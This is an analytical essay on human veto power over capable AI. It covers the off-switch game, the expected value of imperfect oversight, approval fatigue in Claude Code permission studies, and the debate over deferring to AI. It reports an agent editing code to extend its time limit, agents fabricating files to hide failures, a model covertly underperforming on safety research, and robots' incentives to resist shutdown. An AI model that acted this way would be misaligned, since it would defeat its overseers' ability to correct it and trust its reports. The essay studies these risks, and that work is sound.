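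The law leaves some room for this change. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that oversight fit the system's risks and context and that people be able to override any output, but not that someone review each one. The GDPR is the greater obstacle, because a hospital that let software clear patients with no human involvement would probably need one of the exceptions in Article 22.

The power to withdraw a system also depends on being able to work without it. If a hospital cut its reading staff to match the 44% saving in MASAI and then switched the software off, the remaining radiologists would face almost 80% more work. A hospital that relies on this power needs a plan for who would read those scans, and it should rehearse the plan before a faulty update makes it necessary.

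## Keeping a veto over AI systems more capable than their overseers

Brain scans are an unusually good case for deferring to AI. A hospital can test the software on thousands of similar patients, a mistake harms only one patient, and the software just labels the image.

An AI agent that manages a company's servers has tasks that change from day to day, acts instead of advising, and does some things that nobody can undo. An AI that helps a government set its budget, or helps a developer train the next AI, may do work that nobody can judge for years. Any of these systems might outperform the people it works for on every available test. Whether those people should then defer depends on what the tests don't measure and on how much good their power to stop the system would do.

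### The off-switch game

The standard model of a human veto comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action that would be worth some amount, U, to a human. U may be positive or negative, and the robot has only a rough idea of it. The robot has three options:

- It can act without asking, which gives the human U.
- It can switch itself off, which gives her 0.
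- It can propose the action and wait. She then allows it, which gives her U, or switches the robot off, which gives her 0.

If a robot's only aim is to get the best result for a human, and the human always allows good actions and blocks bad ones, the robot should propose an action and wait. It loses nothing by waiting when the action is good, because the human allows it, and it avoids a loss when the action is bad. This is true even if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good. A robot built this way would therefore have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

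The value of the veto is the difference between waiting and the better of the robot's other two options:

value of the veto = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E is the average over everything the robot considers possible, and π(U) is the chance that the human allows an action worth U.

If the human makes mistakes, this value can be negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler can't tell good driving from bad. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they show that

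value of the veto = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction)

A correction is any decision that overrules the robot's best guess, and π′ is how quickly the human's chance of allowing an action rises with its value. The first term is the gain from her pressing the off switch more often when the action is bad. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it just as often but at random, regardless of the action's value. Her veto is worth most when the robot is very unsure and her decisions closely follow the value of the action.

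As an AI gets better at judging what people want, it becomes less uncertain, and the harm from its overseer's mistakes begins to outweigh the benefit of her corrections. A robot that is certain how much an action is worth to her has no reason to defer to her if she might choose wrongly. Designers could make the robot less certain on purpose, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that making a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's irrationality.

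The game covers a single decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about U. With other sources, the robot might have a reason to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. A more serious limitation is the assumption that the robot wants what is best for the human. As Stuart Russell, one of the paper's authors, has pointed out, a robot with any other goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it usually can't reach that goal afterwards.

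### When an imperfect veto is worth having

Suppose an agent proposes an action that gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 50 with probability 0.1. If it acts without asking, the expected value is 4 (9 − 5). Now suppose an overseer with a veto blocks half of the good actions and 80% of the bad ones. The good actions then contribute 4.5 and the bad ones subtract 1, so her veto lowers the expected value to 3.5 even though she stops most of the bad actions.

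If the loss is 80 instead of 50, the expected value without her is only 1, and she raises it to 2.9. The table shows the effect of larger losses.

| Loss from a bad action | Agent acts without asking | Overseer decides | Agent never acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 80 | 1 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 200 | −11 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 300 | −21 | −1.5 | 0 |

Her veto becomes worthwhile when the loss exceeds about 56. Above 225 it is no longer enough, because she lets through one bad action in five, and the losses from those exceed the gains from all the good ones. The company should then keep the agent from attempting such actions at all. A veto is therefore most useful for actions that are dangerous enough to check but whose occasional misses are tolerable.

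Her value also depends heavily on how many good actions she blocks. If she blocked 5% of them instead of half, she would raise the expected value from 4 to 7.55 even if the loss were only 50.

#### Rare disasters

Suppose an AI agent earns $10 on each ordinary task, but one task in 100,000 causes a disaster that costs $1 million. An overseer stops half of the disasters and wrongly blocks 5% of the ordinary tasks. Her veto saves an average of $5 per task and loses about 50 cents in blocked work, for a net gain of about $4.50 per task before the cost of her time.

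Her record would suggest the opposite. In 100,000 tasks, she would block about 5,000 good ones and have an even chance of stopping the one disaster that would typically occur. She would look useless by the earlier break-even test, which counts right and wrong overrides equally. Yet she would still break even at one disaster per million tasks, a rate at which she might retire without ever having stopped one.

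### What a track record cannot show

The case for that overseer depends on how often disasters happen, and a good track record is seldom enough to establish this. If one task in 1,000 caused a disaster, an agent would still have about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without one. At $1 million per disaster, that rate would mean an average loss of $1,000 per task, a hundred times what the agent earns. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 with the same confidence would take about 300,000 tasks without a disaster.

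A hospital can collect that many scans, but nobody can do the same for budgets or newly trained successors. And if the first failure is irreversible, people can't undo the harm by learning from it.

#### Errors that nobody can check

A track record contains only the errors someone noticed, so a system that is often wrong can have a record with no errors if people can't tell its good answers from its bad ones.

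In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well people judge a system with more knowledge than they have. They gave 192 online participants hard questions from specialist fields. GPT-4 answered 75% of these correctly, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. Everyone could question the model freely, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. In a second study, participants searched the internet to check the model's longer answers, and some participants also had research guidance from the model.

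Neither reading both arguments nor searching the internet made people more accurate overall. Reading both arguments did help when the model was wrong. Searching the internet made people more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

An earlier experiment by Bowman and others was more encouraging, because people who talked to a language model beat both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right on factual questions. They suggest that people did well by answering the questions they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't. GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so people's advantage in knowledge is probably smaller today.

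#### Errors that every copy shares

Suppose 1,000 patients have an unusual kind of bleed that radiologists miss half the time. About 500 will get treatment, and doctors who compare cases may notice what the missed patients had in common. If every hospital uses the same software and it can't recognise this bleed, it will miss all 1,000, and checking its results with a second copy won't catch any of them. This could happen even if the software is better than radiologists on average.

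Froomkin and colleagues call dependence on a single mechanised approach a "diagnostic monoculture". The danger is greater with a general-purpose model, because the same flaw could affect hospitals, banks and government offices in the same week.

#### Aims that differ from the users'

Statistics about past performance are useful only if the system will behave the same way in the future. That is a fair assumption for software that labels scans, but a less safe one for an agent that pursues a goal, since the agent may meet the goal in a way its users didn't intend.

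Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* describes a test by Sakana AI of an agent designed to automate scientific research. The company had limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments took too long, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. This shows that an agent can treat a human constraint as an obstacle, though it doesn't show that the agent wanted to escape control. Anyone who checked only whether the agent produced a result would have counted the task as a success.

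A system might also behave well only where people are likely to check. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents could learn which failures their users tend to miss, and cite research in which agents hid failures by fabricating files or substituting sources. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that one of the company's models covertly did worse work on some safety research, a problem that a good average on other tasks would not have revealed.

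A strong record on ordinary tasks can justify deferring to a system on more tasks of the same kind, as it does for the radiologist, but it is much weaker evidence on whether to give that system wider powers.

### How people supervise AI agents

Programmers were among the first people to supervise AI agents every day. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, and for a long time it asked permission by default. Developers could avoid the requests by confining the agent to an isolated part of the computer or by turning the checks off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls turning them off unsafe in most situations.

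#### How often they approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites earlier company data that put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, perhaps because they find more to disagree with in a plan or because they read plans more carefully than commands.

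Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check, a separate AI classifier designed to block destructive or irreversible commands, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

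The testers added very little to the classifier. It let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught 6 of them, or about 5%. They caught about 15% of the commands it blocked. Requiring both to approve every command would have raised the overall catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands the classifier missed were apparently hard for people to catch too, so the two checks were far from independent.

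Anthropic sells the product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Anthropic also reports that among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. But users chose their own mode and may have used different modes for different tasks.

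In August 2026 Anthropic began making the classifier the default for most subscribers. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that it is better than constant approval requests, but points out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. An outside company made 720 such attempts against Claude models protected by the classifier, and none succeeded. Even if each attempt was an independent test, that result can't rule out a success rate of 0.4%, and real attackers will keep trying new methods.

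#### People outside software

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who don't work in software supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the actions that an AI reviewer passed on to them, which included all seven that went too far. A third group began by setting standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

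When asked about the seven actions, the first group approved 40% of them, the second 46% and the third 67%. The standing rules were meant to settle matters in advance, but participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of what the assistant asked for. All three groups felt about equally in control.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which was helpful though nobody had requested it. Participants also had no real money or messages at stake. The first group's veto was still useful, since it blocked about 60% of the excessive actions and only 6% of the necessary ones. In the earlier example with a loss of 50, an overseer who blocked actions at those rates would raise the expected value from 4 to about 6.5.

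#### Why they approve

Permission requests often don't contain enough information for a decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but the file could contain anything.

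Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Practitioners judged an agent's request by its risk, its fit with the task and where the agent was running, but scrutinised it less when they were short of time or trusted the agent. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may just reflect fatigue. They also recommend showing whether an action is reversible and letting users reject a whole approach instead of one command at a time.

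Users seem to delegate more as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%, according to Resilient Cyber. Those users may have learned which tasks are safe to delegate or grown tired of checking, and we can't tell which from the percentages.

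#### Giving overseers something to check

Passi and Singh, who studied agents in a computational biology laboratory, point out that a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it.

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes testing the records that agents leave by whether they give, for every important choice, a condition under which the agent would have chosen differently. Suppose an agent reports that it resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. That account could be true, or merely something a supervisor is likely to accept. If the agent adds that the older version used a function that no longer exists, another person can check the claim and predict what the agent would have done had the function still existed.

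This would be particularly valuable where agents supervise other agents. Each agent may learn to produce what the next will approve, and a person at the top who sees only a chain of approvals has no way to detect the errors. Lumbroso illustrates the idea with a few cases from his own work, so it remains to be shown that such records improve oversight in general. Even a good record takes time to read, and the experiments above suggest that people need help deciding which records are worth reading.

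### Whether deferring now weakens oversight later

Froomkin and colleagues predict that malpractice law will push doctors to follow superior machines. They ask what would happen to medical knowledge if hospitals removed doctors from diagnosis altogether.

The first concern is training data. When a sharper scanner comes into use, software trained on the old images needs new ones, which someone has to label. Today radiologists can do this because they read scans for a living. If hospitals stop employing them, few people will have the skill. Doctors who learn on the job benefit everyone who later relies on their expertise, but no hospital has to pay for that benefit, so each can save money by cutting posts.

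The second concern arises if AI also chooses the treatment. Suppose it always recommends a drug for a certain cancer. Hospitals will collect plenty of data on the drug and none on radiation, so nobody will learn whether radiation would have worked better. If the AI is misdiagnosing a set of symptoms, its records may contain nothing to suggest a different diagnosis. Froomkin and colleagues fear that such a system might stop improving, or follow a mistaken path, without anyone being able to tell, though they don't claim that it must get worse.

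The evidence gets weaker along the chain:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Fear of liability makes doctors follow the AI | Mock jurors blame doctors more for overriding a correct AI, but no known court has ruled on the question |
| Hospitals let AI diagnose alone | In 2018 US regulators approved a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor's input, but most diagnosis still involves doctors |
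| Human expertise declines | The Polish colonoscopy study is suggestive. Fear of AI put some Canadian students off radiology, but in 2017–18 the share of US applicants choosing it was the highest since 2010 |
| AI learns mainly from its own decisions | Predictive policing offers a parallel, since police find more crime where the software sends them. There is no clear medical example |
| Nobody can audit the results | None yet |

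Froomkin and colleagues call their account of the later steps "the most speculative" part of their article. They also accept that cost alone could produce the same result, so changing malpractice law might not be enough. The training-data problem would be smaller if AI could learn from fewer examples. Human medicine also has closed loops, because doctors can't ethically give dying patients a treatment they believe to be inferior just to collect data.

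The evidence from AI agents supports one part of the warning. In Anthropic's experiment and Yan's, people approved many actions they should have stopped, even though nobody faced a lawsuit or a disciplinary hearing for refusing one. Overseers can evidently stop checking without any pressure to defer, so protecting doctors and nurses who override an AI would not by itself preserve their ability to catch its errors.

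#### The effect on training

Mitchell and colleagues describe how careless approval could make later systems harder to oversee. Developers often train models on human feedback. If a tired user approves a confident summary without reading it, and the developer counts the approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries that discourage reading. Users then check even less. There is evidence for parts of this loop, such as people's preference for models that agree with them, but nobody has demonstrated the whole loop.

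One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people pages to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, so people have to follow its plan as it unfolds. The decline among Anthropic's testers happened within one session, so it doesn't show whether people would get better over several years.

Another objection is that better-aligned AI will need less supervision. This may be true, but someone has to establish that a system is better aligned, and approval from people who weren't paying attention is poor evidence of it.

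#### The danger of a false check

Preserving human review can also make things worse. Suppose a reviewer catches 14% of bad actions and blocks 3% of good ones, which is close to Anthropic's figures. In the example with a loss of 50, she raises the expected value from 4 to about 4.4, a small improvement if her time costs little. But if the company, reassured that a human approves everything, gives the agent access to its customer database, and this raises the loss from a bad action to 80, the expected value falls to 1.85. That is less than the 4 it would have had with no reviewer and no database access.

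This is a good argument against relying on a weak check, but not against all human oversight. People who no longer approve each command can instead review plans, decide what the agent may access and test the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier for Anthropic by attacking it with synthetic examples. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of attacks, down from 12%, and it also improved on examples that Anthropic had never seen.

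Deferring to an AI on routine actions can strengthen oversight if people use the time they save to examine the system, but it weakens oversight if they stop examining it or if the company cuts the staff who could have tested it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems a business depends on.

### Handing over decisions

#### Making deference safe

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that as AI gets more capable, organisations will have to defer to it on more and more decisions to stay competitive. Redwood uses "deferring" to mean letting AIs do nearly all the work of building their successors, managing the risks and making strategic decisions, rather than just accepting a single answer. It also expects that control, meaning safeguards that would work even if the AI were trying to defeat them, will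 become infeasible for sufficiently capable systems.

Redwood thinks safe deference requires that the AIs not be scheming (secretly working against the people who rely on them). They must also be competent and well-intentioned on work that people can't check, such as deciding whether a new safety method will still work in a much stronger system. Redwood would hand over work only to AIs slightly above the minimum ability needed, since these are probably easier to align and less able to seize power. People could start by deferring on some tasks and keeping others, such as strategy.

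Redwood hopes that AIs that start out good enough will make their successors more trustworthy, and so keep the process stable. It tentatively estimates that AIs with such a start have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, even with only about a month's lead over outside dangers. But it admits that nobody knows how easy such a start is to achieve, that deferring in a rush would be very risky, and that buying more time would be far better.

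The argument is more persuasive about the pressure than about the remedy. A company that waits for human approval at every step will lose to one that doesn't, provided the faster company avoids a disaster. But Redwood mostly assumes that someone else has solved scheming, which it regards as a large part of the difficulty. Its second requirement is also hard to verify, because people who can't check the work for errors can't easily judge whether an AI is good enough to take it over.

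Redwood wants people to keep making the long-run decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth, and AIs to remain open to correction by some human group. This control is meaningful only if the group can still understand the choices it faces after AIs have done years of work on its behalf.

#### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI companies argued publicly about whether humans should keep the final say over AI. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming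 Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

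Amodei's distinction is sound for clear cases. A passenger who lets a car choose when to brake hasn't given up any political power. The line is harder to draw when an institution delegates thousands of tasks. Suppose a benefits agency lets an AI assess each claim, then draft the rules for assessing claims, then advise ministers on whether the rules work. Each step might look like a task and might improve the average decision. But by the end, ministers would depend on the AI for both the policy and the evidence about it. They could still vote to change the policy, but they might have no independent reason to do so.

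One way to apply the distinction is to ask whether people could still find out that the system was failing, and replace it, without relying on the system. A city can compare accident figures and take self-driving cars off the road. The agency could do something similar if it kept some experienced assessors and had them decide a random sample of claims without the AI.

#### Limits on capability

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Developers could pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

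An agreement like this would address a weakness in Redwood's plan, because developers who aren't racing each other have more time to test whether deference is safe. It would work only if the important competitors joined and could verify one another's compliance.

It would also need a good measure of when to stop. The suggested measure is perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text and doesn't measure whether overseers can catch the model's mistakes. A model that runs a power grid needs much stronger safeguards than one that answers questions in a chat window, even if both predict text equally well. Developers could instead base each limit on tests of oversight. For example, they could require overseers to catch nearly all of the serious errors that independent testers plant in a system's work. Nobody yet knows how to run that test on work that no human can check.
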